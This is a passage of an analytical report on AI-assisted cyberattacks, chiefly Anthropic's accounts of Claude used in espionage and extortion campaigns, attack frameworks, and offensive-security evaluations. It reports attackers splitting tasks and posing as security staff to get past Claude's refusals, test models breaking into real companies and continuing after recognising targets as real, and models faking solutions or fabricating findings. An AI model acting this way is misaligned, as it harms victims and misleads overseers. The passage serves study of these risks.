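If the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work ($a$ between 0.8 and 0.9), the human share of the total effort, $h$, is 10 to 20 per cent only if $t = 1$, meaning strategy took no effort. If strategy made up a quarter of the effort, people contributed 33 to 40 per cent. Anthropic most likely made one rough estimate of the work it could see and used "tactical" loosely.

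The wording has also varied. In its public announcement, Anthropic says Claude performed 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign", which would include choosing the targets. In written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives in December, Logan Graham said Claude automated 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign's tasks, and that people reviewed its output and directed it in the rest. In his spoken statement, he gave the figure as a share of the work that humans previously had to do. That compares the campaign with a hypothetical one without AI, so it would leave out anything Claude did that a human team would not have bothered with.

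The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes the figure as a share of the effort "involved in an intrusion". But Anthropic's estimate covers the whole campaign, including the attempted intrusions that failed, which were most of them.

### What the traffic could show

Anthropic says it based the estimate on the operation's speed, the number of requests and patterns of activity. This is a reasonable method, because if one typed instruction is followed by 200 requests in which the model reads a result and issues the next command, nobody was directing each step. Anthropic also noticed that far more data went into Claude than text came out, and concluded that Claude was analysing stolen material instead of writing explanations for a person to read.

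Speed is good evidence that people were not typing the commands, but weaker evidence that Claude was making the decisions. A burst of 3,000 requests at two per second, which would fit Anthropic's corrected peak rate, would last 25 minutes. Claude was also working on several targets at once, and thirty copies each making one request every ten seconds would together produce three requests per second. Some of the requests may also have followed fixed rules in the attackers' software, since Anthropic attributes the moves from one phase to the next partly to that software's "orchestration logic".

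The method also misses any human work done without Claude, so the human share is more likely to be too low than too high.

### The two timed examples

Anthropic's report gives times for finding and exploiting a flaw and for stealing data from a database. It also lists the steps that Claude and the operator took in each task.

| | Exploiting a flaw | Stealing from a database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's time | 1–4 hours | 2–6 hours |
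| Operator's time | 2–10 minutes | 5–20 minutes |
| Human share of the time | About 1–14% | About 1–14% |
| Steps listed for Claude | 14 | 9 |
| Steps listed for the operator | 2 | 2 |
| Human share of the listed steps | 12.5% | 18% |
| Who gave the approval | The operator | The operator |

The range for the human share of time is wide because its low end combines the operator's shortest time with Claude's longest, and its high end does the reverse. If quick reviews went with quick attacks and slow reviews with slow ones, the human share was 3 to 5 per cent. Claude's share would then be about 95 per cent, more than the 80 to 90 per cent Anthropic claims for the whole campaign. Either Anthropic's figure does not measure time, or people were busier in other parts of the campaign.

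Counting the listed steps comes closer to Anthropic's figure. The operator's two steps, reviewing Claude's findings and approving the next move, make up 12.5 and 18 per cent of the steps in the two examples, both within the 10 to 20 per cent that Anthropic's figure leaves for humans. This also fits Graham's written testimony, which refers to tasks. The match may be a coincidence, and it depends on how finely the work is divided. In the exploitation example, Anthropic groups Claude's 14 steps under five headings. Counting those headings instead of the steps raises the operator's share from 12.5 to 29 per cent for the same work.

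Time is not a good measure of effort either. Much of an hour of scanning is spent waiting for replies, and a human hacker running the same scanner would wait too. Ten minutes of an experienced operator's judgement may matter more if it prevents a mistake that would alert the victim.

The minutes counted for the operators may also leave out time they spent checking Claude's results. Anthropic says the operators had to validate all of Claude's claimed results carefully because some were false, and Graham testified that this took them extra time. They could try one password in two minutes, but checking hours of work would take longer.

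### Approval points

The announcement mentions "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". A "campaign" here is probably the attack on one target, because the full report describes operators starting campaigns by specifying a target and Claude running several campaigns at once. The full report names three of these decisions: whether to go from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials for lateral movement, and which data to take and keep. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram where a person checks Claude's output or sends Claude back to do more work.

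People therefore made nearly all the decisions to escalate an attack. The possible exception was the use of stolen credentials, for which the AI may not always have needed permission.

An approval could be very short. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, repeats three examples from The Wall Street Journal: "yes, continue", "don't continue" and "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" In the last example, the operator went beyond approval by noticing a possible mistake and making Claude reconsider. The models lacked this kind of help when evaluators tested them alone.

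Anthropic has not said how often the operators told Claude to continue and how often they stopped or corrected it. If they almost always let it continue, the approval points were close to a formality, but if they often intervened, the few minutes they spent may have decided which intrusions succeeded.

It is also unclear whether Claude needed the approvals. Graham testified that the attack "fundamentally required" a human at certain points and that the models asked for permission to go on. But the attackers built the framework and could decide where Claude had to stop. They may have distrusted its results, which would point to a limit on what Claude could do. Or their superiors may have wanted a person to authorise each break-in at a foreign government, regardless of what Claude could do.

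Even if every approval was necessary, the operators did not have to spend much time on them. At 2 to 20 minutes each, as in the two examples, four to six approvals would take 8 minutes to 2 hours per target, or 4 to 60 hours for 30 targets. Attempts that failed early would have needed fewer approvals, so one person could plausibly have supervised the entire campaign in a week or two.

### The framework and the ten-person estimate

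Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten people. He added that a human operator was still necessary, which was why Anthropic had called the operation "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Graham's preliminary estimate was also that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator.

Ten people out of eleven is 91 per cent, which roughly agrees with the 80 to 90 per cent figure. This is not independent confirmation, because Graham cited that figure in support of the ten-person estimate. The estimate is also about labour saved, and an operator could save that much labour while still making the decisions.

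Neither figure seems to include the work of building the attack framework, which according to Klein was the hardest part of the system. CyberScoop reported that the framework handled scripting and server setup, and that connecting Claude to the hacking tools also took planning and programming skill.

The more often the attackers used the framework, the less the work of building it adds to the human share. Suppose they spent 300 hours building it, and Claude then worked for 10 hours on each target. Leaving out time spent on approvals, the builders would account for half of the combined hours with 30 targets, but only about 9 percent with 300. The larger campaign would look much more autonomous by this measure, although Claude would be no more capable and the operators would approve the same steps for each target.

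Other attackers can now skip most of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that anyone could download public frameworks, such as PentAGI, that reproduced much of the same software.

### Published scales of autonomy

Engineers who work on self-driving cars avoid a single percentage and use levels defined by what the driver still has to do. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapts these levels to hacking tools. At Level 1, a person makes every decision and uses conventional tools. At Level 2, a language model suggests a plan and the person carries it out. At Level 3, the system can scan and exploit by itself in well-defined situations, but people handle unusual cases and check the results. Level 4 systems also propose fixes and need little human help, and a Level 5 system would need none under any conditions. (Level 0, working with no tools at all, is impossible in practice.)

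Mayoral-Vilches published the scale in June 2025, before Anthropic disclosed either campaign, and included a rule that applies to the espionage campaign. A system that cannot continue until a person clicks is at Level 3 at most, and one whose actions anyone can veto cannot be at Level 5. Mayoral-Vilches was criticizing XBOW, an AI hacking system whose makers advertised that it required no human input, although their staff reviewed its findings before submitting them to a bug bounty site.

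By this rule, the espionage campaign was at Level 3. The extortion campaign probably was too, because Claude carried out actions itself rather than just recommending them. The scale therefore doesn't capture the main difference between the campaigns. It also separates Level 3 from Level 4 partly by the ability to fix flaws, which is no use to an attacker.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), which was designed for teams defending a network, has a separate level for AI that acts with human approval. The espionage campaign fits that level fairly well, but the extortion campaign doesn't, because its operator apparently switched off the requests for approval but continued to give instructions.

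The risk scores that Guru and colleagues gave to banned accounts combine the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm, so the espionage campaign's maximum score of 100 does not show how autonomous it was. The choice of tool is also weak evidence of autonomy, since 80 per cent of the attackers in their study used Claude Code. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement inside networks, as the attackers in both of the 2025 campaigns did.

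### Placing the two campaigns

A simpler scale with four steps, based on who decides what happens next, separates the campaigns better.

| Role of the AI | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|
| Adviser | A person decides and carries out each action |
| Operator under direction | A person assigns each job, and the AI chooses how to do it and carries it out |
| Operator between approval points | The AI goes from job to job until it reaches a point where a person must approve |
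| Fully independent | The AI goes from a general goal to the result, and no person has to act |

The extortion campaign fits best under "operator under direction", but Anthropic's description of it changed. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that AI was making both strategic and tactical decisions about targets, exploitation and extortion. In November, comparing the case with the espionage campaign, it said that humans had been "very much in the loop directing operations".

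Both could be true if the operator assigned the jobs and Claude worked out how to do them. The simulated session summary in the August report supports this, as the operator tells Claude to break in "using supplied access details", look for valuable systems and move on to the next victim when finished. The November report also says the attacker began the intrusions with compromised VPNs. If a person supplied the logins, Claude contributed less to the break-ins than its scanning of thousands of VPN gateways might suggest.

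The real session logs could raise or lower the estimate of Claude's autonomy in this case. If Claude went from a first scan to a finished ransom note on a single instruction, it worked more independently than the spies' copies of Claude. If the operator typed an instruction after nearly every result, Claude was closer to an adviser that could also run commands. The disabled confirmations don't settle this, because a person can turn off permission requests and still direct every step.

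The espionage campaign belongs under "operator between approval points". It would be classed as closer to full independence if records showed that the operators approved almost everything within seconds, without changes. It would be classed as less autonomous if they had often corrected Claude, or if the framework's fixed rules had chosen most of the next steps.

Neither campaign was fully autonomous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out an end-to-end cyberattack in the real world. It attributes this to failures in long attacks, where the systems issue irrelevant commands and cannot recover from simple errors without a person. Klein's statement, quoted by OODA Loop, that Claude had executed the extortion campaign "end-to-end" seems to contradict the report. But Klein probably meant that Claude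 took part in every stage, while the report uses the term for attacks that need no human in between.

Some attackers have since removed approval points that the spies kept. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, whose agents looked for flaws in a target's web applications and exploited them on live systems without supervision. In the espionage campaign, Claude had to stop for approval between those two steps. Another criminal's agents extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for the accounts of over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says the agents did "nearly all" of the work, again without explaining how it measured this. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

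### Two meanings of "mostly-autonomous"

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* concluded that the model could not conduct "mostly-autonomous" operations. This conclusion raises the same problem of what to count, because the espionage campaign is a counterexample under some definitions of the phrase but not others.

| An operation is mostly autonomous if | Is the campaign a counterexample? |
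|---|---|
| The model carries out most of the tasks | Yes |
| The model is working for most of the time | Yes |
| The model decides when to escalate the attack | No |
| The model gets from a goal to the stolen data with no human input | No |
| The model does most of the work, including building the framework | Unknown without the builders' hours |

The ordinary meaning of "mostly" is closer to the definitions based on tasks or time, and under those definitions the campaign contradicts the card. The spies used an older model than Sonnet 4.5, but they also had a kind of framework that Sonnet 4.5 did not have in its tests.

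But the simulated networks tested the strictest definition of autonomy, since nobody could help the model. A model that fails under those conditions might succeed if a person briefly intervenes five times, and the operation would still be mostly autonomous in the ordinary sense. So it does not follow from Sonnet 4.5's failures there that it could not conduct mostly autonomous operations, though Anthropic took them as a sign of this.

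The red teamers separately reached the same conclusion, but the card has too little detail about their sessions to show which definition they used. If they could correct the model during the sessions, the campaign is stronger evidence against their judgement than against the conclusion from the simulated networks.

The card's own analysis implies that autonomy matters less for an attacker like this one. It says that less sophisticated groups generally need to automate most parts of an attack to cause serious consequences, while for sophisticated groups, including states, the model may need to contribute only a smaller proportion to make a difference. A state group could therefore get substantial help from a model that was not mostly autonomous by any definition.

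## The attackers' framework compared with evaluators' test set-ups

In the espionage campaign, Claude worked inside software that divided up each attack, kept records and stopped where a person had to approve the next step. In Anthropic's tests, the model had a terminal, some standard hacking tools and a goal. Some of these differences gave the attackers an advantage that the tests could not show, while others made the tests easier than a real break-in.

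### How the framework worked

According to Anthropic, an orchestrator split each attack into small technical jobs and assigned them to sub-agents, separate copies of Claude. One copy might scan for flaws while another tested stolen passwords or extracted data. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and no copy had the full context of the break-in. Splitting the work probably also helped the copies keep to their tasks. Singer and colleagues had suspected that old output accumulating in a model's memory made it harder for the model to keep to a plan, and a copy with a single job accumulates less of it.

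Anthropic describes the orchestrator in two ways that do not quite match. It first writes that Claude itself splits up the attacks, but in the next paragraph it calls Claude an "execution engine" and writes that the software around it tracks the attack, moves it from phase to phase and combines the results. If the second description is right, the spies reversed the arrangement used with Incalmo, where the model made the plan and prewritten code carried it out. A test that requires the model to plan a whole attack would then have measured an ability that the spies hardly needed.

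The attackers connected Claude to its tools through several MCP servers, which let it run commands on dedicated attack machines, control a web browser, analyse code and test suspected flaws systematically. Another server listened for callbacks, the connections a target's system makes to the attackers when an exploit has worked. The code the attackers wrote themselves was mostly for joining the tools together.

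### The two set-ups side by side

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 with a code editor and a Kali Linux terminal that could keep several sessions open and had tools such as Metasploit. Each task came with basic instructions about the goal. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a nearly identical description from the Claude 4 system card. In May, Claude Opus 4 could also use the Incalmo toolkit on the cyber ranges.

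| | Espionage framework | Claude 4 and Sonnet 4.5 tests | Who had it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Ordinary hacking tools and a browser, connected through MCP | Ordinary hacking tools in a terminal | Attackers, slightly |
| Memory | Files that lasted for days and passed between operators | Lasted for one attempt | Attackers |
| Parallel runs | Many sub-agents and several targets | One model per attempt | Attackers |
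| Human input | Approvals and occasional corrections | None | Attackers |
| Budget | Unknown, but thousands of requests at the peak | Up to 30 attempts per puzzle; 5 per range for Sonnet 4.5 | Probably attackers |
| Choice of target | People chose about 30 organisations | Evaluators set tasks that all had a solution | Depends on the attacker's aim |
| Feedback | Callbacks for exploits, otherwise human checks | A flag or a known set of files | Test models |
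| Active defenders | Real organisations, whose responses are unknown | None on the ranges | Test models |
| Penalty for failure | Possible alarms, lockouts and banned accounts | None | Test models |

It is hard to tell whether the choice of targets makes tests easier or harder than real attacks. Evaluators make sure each target has a way in, so the model never wastes a whole run on a system without one. But they also count every failure against the model, while an attacker who needs only a few victims, and doesn't care which, loses only some computing time on failed attempts.

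The attackers also had to pose as employees of security firms to get Claude's cooperation, and to hide from Anthropic while they worked, neither of which the table shows. The evaluators had a cooperative model. Anthropic monitored the Sonnet 4.5 tests for refusals and found that refusals did not lower the scores. Testing a cooperative model is the right way to measure what it can do, but it overstates what an attacker can get out of the commercial product.

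### When repeated attempts help

A pass@30 score measures the chance of succeeding at least once in 30 tries. For an attacker with a 5 per cent chance at each independent try, that is 79 per cent. The attacker can make all 30 tries on its own copy of one program, or try once at each of 30 organisations. Either works as long as failed tries do the attacker little harm. With 30 organisations, the attacker would average 1.5 break-ins and have only about a 6 per cent chance of four or more. If the spies did get into four of their roughly 30 targets, their chance at each was probably higher than 5 per cent.

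The odds are much worse against a single alert target. Suppose every failed try carries a one-in-five risk that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. If $p$ is the chance of success at each try and $d$ is the risk of discovery after a failure, the chance of ever getting in is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d} = \frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.2} \approx 0.21$$

That is the limit however many tries the attacker is prepared to make.

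In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) call a target "stateful" if earlier attempts change how it behaves, as when a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords. They treat an attack on such a target as a single attempt, but point out that an attacker can first gather information about the victim, build an imitation of its systems and practise on that. The victim then doesn't see the failed attempts, although the practice helps only as far as the imitation matches the real systems.

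The 79 per cent figure also exaggerates what retries achieve across many tasks, because it assumes the same chance on each. In Anthropic's tests on CyberGym, the benchmark built on flaws in real open-source software, Sonnet 4.5 found previously unknown flaws in 5 per cent of projects with one try and in just over 33 per cent with 30. If its chance had been the same on every project, 30 tries would have found flaws in 79 per cent. The model evidently had a fair chance with some projects and almost none with others, where extra tries achieved little. Even so, 30 tries found flaws in more than six times as many projects as one try did.

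The success rate for reproducing flaws from a description rose from 28.9 per cent with one try to 66.7 per cent with 30. Anthropic limited the single try to $2 but set no limit for the 30, so retries do not account for the whole increase. Anthropic also found that successful tries cost $0.81 on average, compared with $1.53 for all tries, so an attacker could save money by stopping long runs early.

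### The "sizable overhang"

Anthropic warned in the Sonnet 4.5 card that its tests might underestimate models, leaving a possible "sizable overhang", meaning ability that a model already has but existing tests do not fully bring out.

The card contains some evidence for this. Under the same $2 limit, Sonnet 4 scored higher on CyberGym when Anthropic ran the test than when the benchmark's creators did. The creators allowed the model 100 rounds and at most 2,048 tokens of output. Anthropic allowed it up to 200,000 tokens and let it summarise its work and start with a fresh memory up to ten times. Anthropic thinks these changes explain the improvement.

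In another example, Sonnet 4.5 had to sort 197 program crashes by severity. It took shortcuts and did poor work when it looked at all of them at once, but it did much better when it could revise its method about 30 times over three hours, and it picked out six promising candidates. Anthropic presents this as an anecdote, but it suggests that the same model can look careless or competent depending on how its users organise the work.

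Wei and colleagues had tried to measure such effects in May 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude 4. They used a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and assumed that the attacker gets no outside help. The attacker can still improve the agent in five ways:

- Run it again from the start.
- Allow more rounds of commands in each run.
- Have the model read its last failed attempt and rewrite its instructions.
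- Train the model further on its own successful attempts.
- Have the model redesign the agent's workflow, meaning the order in which it plans, uses tools and checks results.

On 36 puzzles from a competition for high school students, the original agent solved 58 per cent in one try each. The team raised this by more than 40 per cent, to above 81 per cent, with less than $36 of computing. Rewriting the instructions after each failure worked best, ahead of plain retries, and needed only one extra request to the model each time. Allowing more rounds helped less than one might expect because the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

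The further training needed only 33 successful attempts to improve the model's performance on new puzzles. Too much training made the model's answers more alike, so additional tries helped less.

The headline gain compares one try by the original agent with several by the improved one, so it applies to targets that the attacker can reset. The benefit would be smaller for a live network, since training and workflow changes have to happen beforehand and require more computing. The puzzles were also easy and the model was weak, so the study cannot show how much Claude would have gained, but it does show that pass@30 is not an upper limit. The tests in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card had used only one of the five methods, varying the number of tries. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least keep raising the number of tries and rounds until scores stop improving.

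The spies could also correct the agent using knowledge that the model did not have, which this study ruled out.

### ARTEMIS and the university network

The published test that most resembles the spies' set-up came out in December 2025. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten human professionals look for weaknesses in a large university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The agents and professionals all started with an ordinary student account.

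The team, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI, built a framework called ARTEMIS. A supervisor model assigns jobs to sub-agents, with instructions written for each job, and keeps a task list and notes. Another component checks findings before ARTEMIS submits them. ARTEMIS periodically summarises its progress, clears its memory and carries on, which lets it work for many hours. Up to eight sub-agents ran at once. No person helped ARTEMIS during the main test.

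The team tried two versions. One used only OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents and rotated Claude, OpenAI and Google models as supervisor. Both Claude models in the second version, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, had been available to the attackers.

| Participant | Model | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | None | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS | Claude, OpenAI and Google models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
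| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Cybench agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| Cybench agent | GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | 0 | None |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | Refused | None |

The score rewards finding serious or technically difficult flaws. By this measure, the mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals.

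The three GPT-5 results are the most useful for judging the software, because they all came from the same model. On the network of 8,000 machines, ARTEMIS scored almost three times as much as the Cybench agent. On the Cybench puzzles, the two scored 48.6 and 45.9 per cent, a difference of about one puzzle. An evaluator who had compared them only on puzzles would have concluded that the framework hardly mattered. A framework has much more to organise across 8,000 machines than in a puzzle on one machine.

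Part of ARTEMIS's advantage was that it kept working longer. The Cybench agent stopped after less than two hours and Codex in under 20 minutes, while Lin and colleagues counted ten hours of ARTEMIS's work. This difference doesn't make the comparison unfair, because one purpose of a framework is to keep a model working that long.

The Incalmo toolkit had let models empty the databases in a simulated reenactment of the Equifax breach, but on this network it got stuck at reconnaissance because its sequence of tasks was too rigid. This was consistent with Anthropic's statement in February that the toolkit did not yet work outside the simulations.

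Claude Code refused the task, but Sonnet 4 carried it out inside ARTEMIS without refusing. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the framework and the wording of its instructions. That explanation fits the espionage campaign, where Claude Code complied inside the attackers' framework. A model's refusal in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse in another.

The team also tested the effect of a little human help by giving the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints, in varying detail, about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. With hints, it found each flaw at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had more trouble noticing flaws than exploiting them. Although the test covered only four flaws, it is the best available measurement of the effect of human help, which Anthropic's tests left out. It also suggests that an experienced operator is most useful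 for pointing the agent in the right direction, which takes very little time.

Some mistakes came from the way ARTEMIS worked. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a remote-control web page, but ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface, reported some minor faults and moved on. ARTEMIS did better on an older server whose outdated page would not load in modern browsers. The humans gave up, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in. The spies' framework included browser control, which might have helped with the graphical interface.

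The mixed-model version, which came second, cost $59 an hour, close to the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional tester. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour but did less well.

ARTEMIS had some help that an attacker would not get. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. A researcher also watched each agent and could stop it. On the other hand, the test lasted ten hours, while professional tests usually last one or two weeks, and the scoring gave extra credit for difficulty, which would not matter to an attacker. The test involved only one network and ten people, so the exact ranking means little. The large gap between frameworks running the same model is more convincing.

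### Evaluations that reached real companies

In 2026 some evaluations accidentally turned into real attacks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations while trying to solve CTF puzzles in test environments built by Irregular. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

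Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of runs that the first search had missed. A much wider search found nothing else as serious.

In one incident, the puzzle's invented company had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows. It did this in four runs. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of them belonged to a security company and leaked login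 details, which the model used to get into that company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application.

These incidents are good evidence that the skills in the tests carry over to real systems. Anthropic reports that each run used a single copy of Claude, working for 10 to 34 hours without an elaborate attack framework or a human operator. The methods were mostly basic, such as exploiting weak passwords and reading login details from a page that should not have been public. These cases fit Anthropic's prediction in the Sonnet 4.5 card that specialised software would become less necessary as models improved.

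The undefended test ranges also look less unrealistic, because Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations in its July report and neither had noticed the intrusion.

But the incidents are much weaker evidence about 2025. The models were newer and considerably stronger than those the spies had used, and they ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's commercial products. Six runs out of 141,006 is not a success rate either, because a model that already had a reachable target had little reason to look elsewhere. The research model scanned thousands of targets and found a single victim, another case in which the attacker lost little by failing. This does not show that the model could have broken into a company chosen in advance.

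Test scores would exaggerate the danger if models stopped once they knew that a target was real. In July, Anthropic thought the models had mostly mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too strong and said the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real, assumed it was a permitted target and continued. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 the output from its own run piece by piece, without the context, the model judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, it had clearly made that judgement at only about 1 per cent of its steps.

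Misleading instructions cannot explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate incident that AISI reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test where AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

Only the research model stopped attacking after concluding that its target was real. When Anthropic reran parts of that attack to see what else might have happened, the model usually kept going.

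## Fabricated findings and other agent errors

Anthropic reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" while working on its own for the spies. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The spies therefore had to check its results.

Anthropic gave no error rate, so "frequently" could mean one claim in three or one in twenty. It also published no transcripts and did not say how many of the failed intrusions such errors caused. It used "hallucination" for inventing a password, misreading a server's reply and overrating a genuine document, though these faults probably had different causes.

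The false login details are puzzling because Claude was supposed to test them. It may have reported some before trying them, or mistaken a failed login for a successful one. Some passwords may also have worked until the victim changed them.

### Why tests miss false claims

A capture-the-flag (CTF) test awards points only for correct flags and usually doesn't penalise wrong answers. Two agents that each solve five puzzles out of ten would therefore both score 50 per cent, even if one reported that it failed the rest and the other invented answers for them. Half of the second agent's reports would be false.

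Scoring over repeated attempts hides even more of these errors. At pass@30, an agent solves a task if one of its 30 runs finds the flag, even if the other 29 end with false claims of success. The scoring software discards those 29 automatically. An attacker on a real network would have 30 reports and no easy way to tell which was true. Testing them takes time, and a failed login may alert the victim.

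In cyber range tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic defined reliability as the number of attempts, out of five, in which the model obtained at least one important file. These tests also left out how often the model claimed to have files that it had not taken.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government AI institutes in which two openly released models attempted puzzles from Cybench and another collection, InterCode. The researchers used language models to scan the transcripts and found false, misleading or unjustified statements in 94.7 per cent of failed runs and 47.8 per cent of successful ones. A correct flag was therefore poor evidence that the rest of the agent's account was accurate. The percentages are rough, because the definition was broad and the scanning models made mistakes. A narrower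 scan for invented solutions found them only in what the researchers called a large minority of runs.

A test can also give credit for an attack that never happened. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes an InterCode puzzle in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download and run a program. The download failed, but the agent called the puzzle "well-known" and produced the correct flag, presumably from memory. The two models in the government exercise failed what may be the same puzzle in all ten attempts, also because they could not download a file. An intruder cannot rely on memory in this way when attacking a network that has never been breached, because its passwords have not been published.

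### How errors add up over an intrusion

Suppose an intrusion has six steps, each of which depends on the one before, and the agent gets each step right 80 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six steps succeed is

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

Checks that raise the reliability of each step to 95 per cent would make the whole intrusion almost three times as likely to succeed:

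$$0.95^6 \approx 0.74$$

These figures are illustrative, since Anthropic published none for Claude, but they show why approval points helped the attackers, even if each took only a few minutes. A person who catches a false claim early prevents hours of work based on it, and can stop the agent before it tries something that might set off an alarm.

The checks have to be good, though. Say the agent gets one more try whenever a check catches an error, and is again right 80 per cent of the time. To bring the step up to 95 per cent, the check must catch a share $c$ of the errors such that

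$$0.8 + 0.2 \times c \times 0.8 = 0.95$$

which gives $c \approx 0.94$. An operator who skimmed Claude's report and clicked "approve" would probably not achieve that. In Anthropic's two timed examples, the operators reviewed Claude's "findings and recommendations", and a fabricated result can look perfectly convincing in a summary. To catch it, someone has to look at the original output or try the password.

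Approval points also do little to catch what the agent overlooks. If Claude missed a flaw, its report contained no claim about it for the operator to check.

### Faked solutions to impossible tasks

Anthropic had measured a related fault in its own models. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, the company gave several models programming problems that it had deliberately made impossible. Each model could keep trying until it gave up or faked a solution, for example by writing a program that just returned the answers needed to pass the tests. In some runs, Anthropic told the model not to fake solutions and to say so if the task was unreasonable.

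| Model | Faked a solution, no warning | Faked a solution despite the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 85% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 20% |

The spies could have used any of the first four models, but these percentages do not measure how often Claude gave them false findings. Anthropic designed the test to provoke cheating and ran it outside Claude Code, whose standard set-up made cheating less likely. On another set of difficult problems, which Anthropic chose because earlier models had cheated on them, Opus 4.1 cheated 14 per cent of the time.

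The dishonesty also differs in kind, because a false password fails the first time someone uses it, while a faked program can pass the tests it was written for.

In both situations, the model may have no honest way to succeed. Most of the attempted intrusions in the espionage campaign failed. Where a network had no weakness that Claude could exploit, the correct report was that it had found nothing. Hacking puzzles and cyber ranges always have a solution, so they never test whether a model will report finding nothing.

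The results also suggest that attackers can reduce the problem with little effort. A short warning cut Opus 4.1's rate from 80 to 45 per cent. Anthropic said that Sonnet 4.5 was likely to notice and correct its mistakes after simple prompting. An operator who asked Claude whether it was sure may have got a similar result.

### False findings by security agents

The closest published parallel to Claude's false credentials comes from ARTEMIS, the framework that competed with professionals on a university network. Lin and colleagues found that it reported logging in with default passwords when the logins had failed. The server returned "200 OK", which normally means a request succeeded, but it had only sent ARTEMIS back to the login page. A person using a browser would have seen the login page immediately.

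ARTEMIS made such mistakes despite its built-in check on findings. Of the 41 findings submitted by ARTEMIS and the other agents, 14 were invalid, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. Invalid findings are not necessarily fabricated, and the agents were looking for flaws rather than stealing data. But they were working on a real network, with no flags to confirm whether they were right.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source hacking frameworks on a set of puzzles, each solved by finding a hidden string called a flag. More than 15 researchers spent four months reviewing over 1,500 logs and found that 8 of the 13 frameworks had reported a false flag at least once, for instance by mistaking a piece of encoded text for the real one.

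In one case, a framework had done the hard part of the attack by working out how to combine two flaws in a website. It then uploaded a test message that happened to be in the format of a flag. When the website displayed the message, the framework mistook it for the answer and failed. This error resembles Claude's overstated findings more than its fabricated data, because the output was real but misinterpreted. However, the agents had been told to expect a flag in these puzzles, which may have made them more likely to see one. The count of eight frameworks also does not show what share of runs went wrong.

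Agents sometimes make false reports because they have lost information. In *Agentic Security*, Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe a security test in which their own system wrote confidently about files it had never opened. The agent had worked in one long session, and its early evidence no longer fitted into the text it could process at once. It could not detect the loss because a model cannot distinguish evidence it has lost from evidence that never existed.

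Noumi and colleagues estimate how quickly this happens. A model that can process 200,000 tokens might need 12,000 for its instructions and 28,000 for each phase of the work. It then has room for

$$\frac{200{,}000 - 12{,}000}{28{,}000} \approx 6.7$$

phases before it starts to lose the earliest ones. If a separate agent handles each phase and passes on a summary of 1,500 tokens, about 19 times as many phases fit.

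The spies' framework, with its sub-agents and shared records, should likewise have reduced errors caused by forgetting. But if one agent wrote a false claim into the records, the next agent or operator could treat it as fact.

### Nonsense as evidence of AI use

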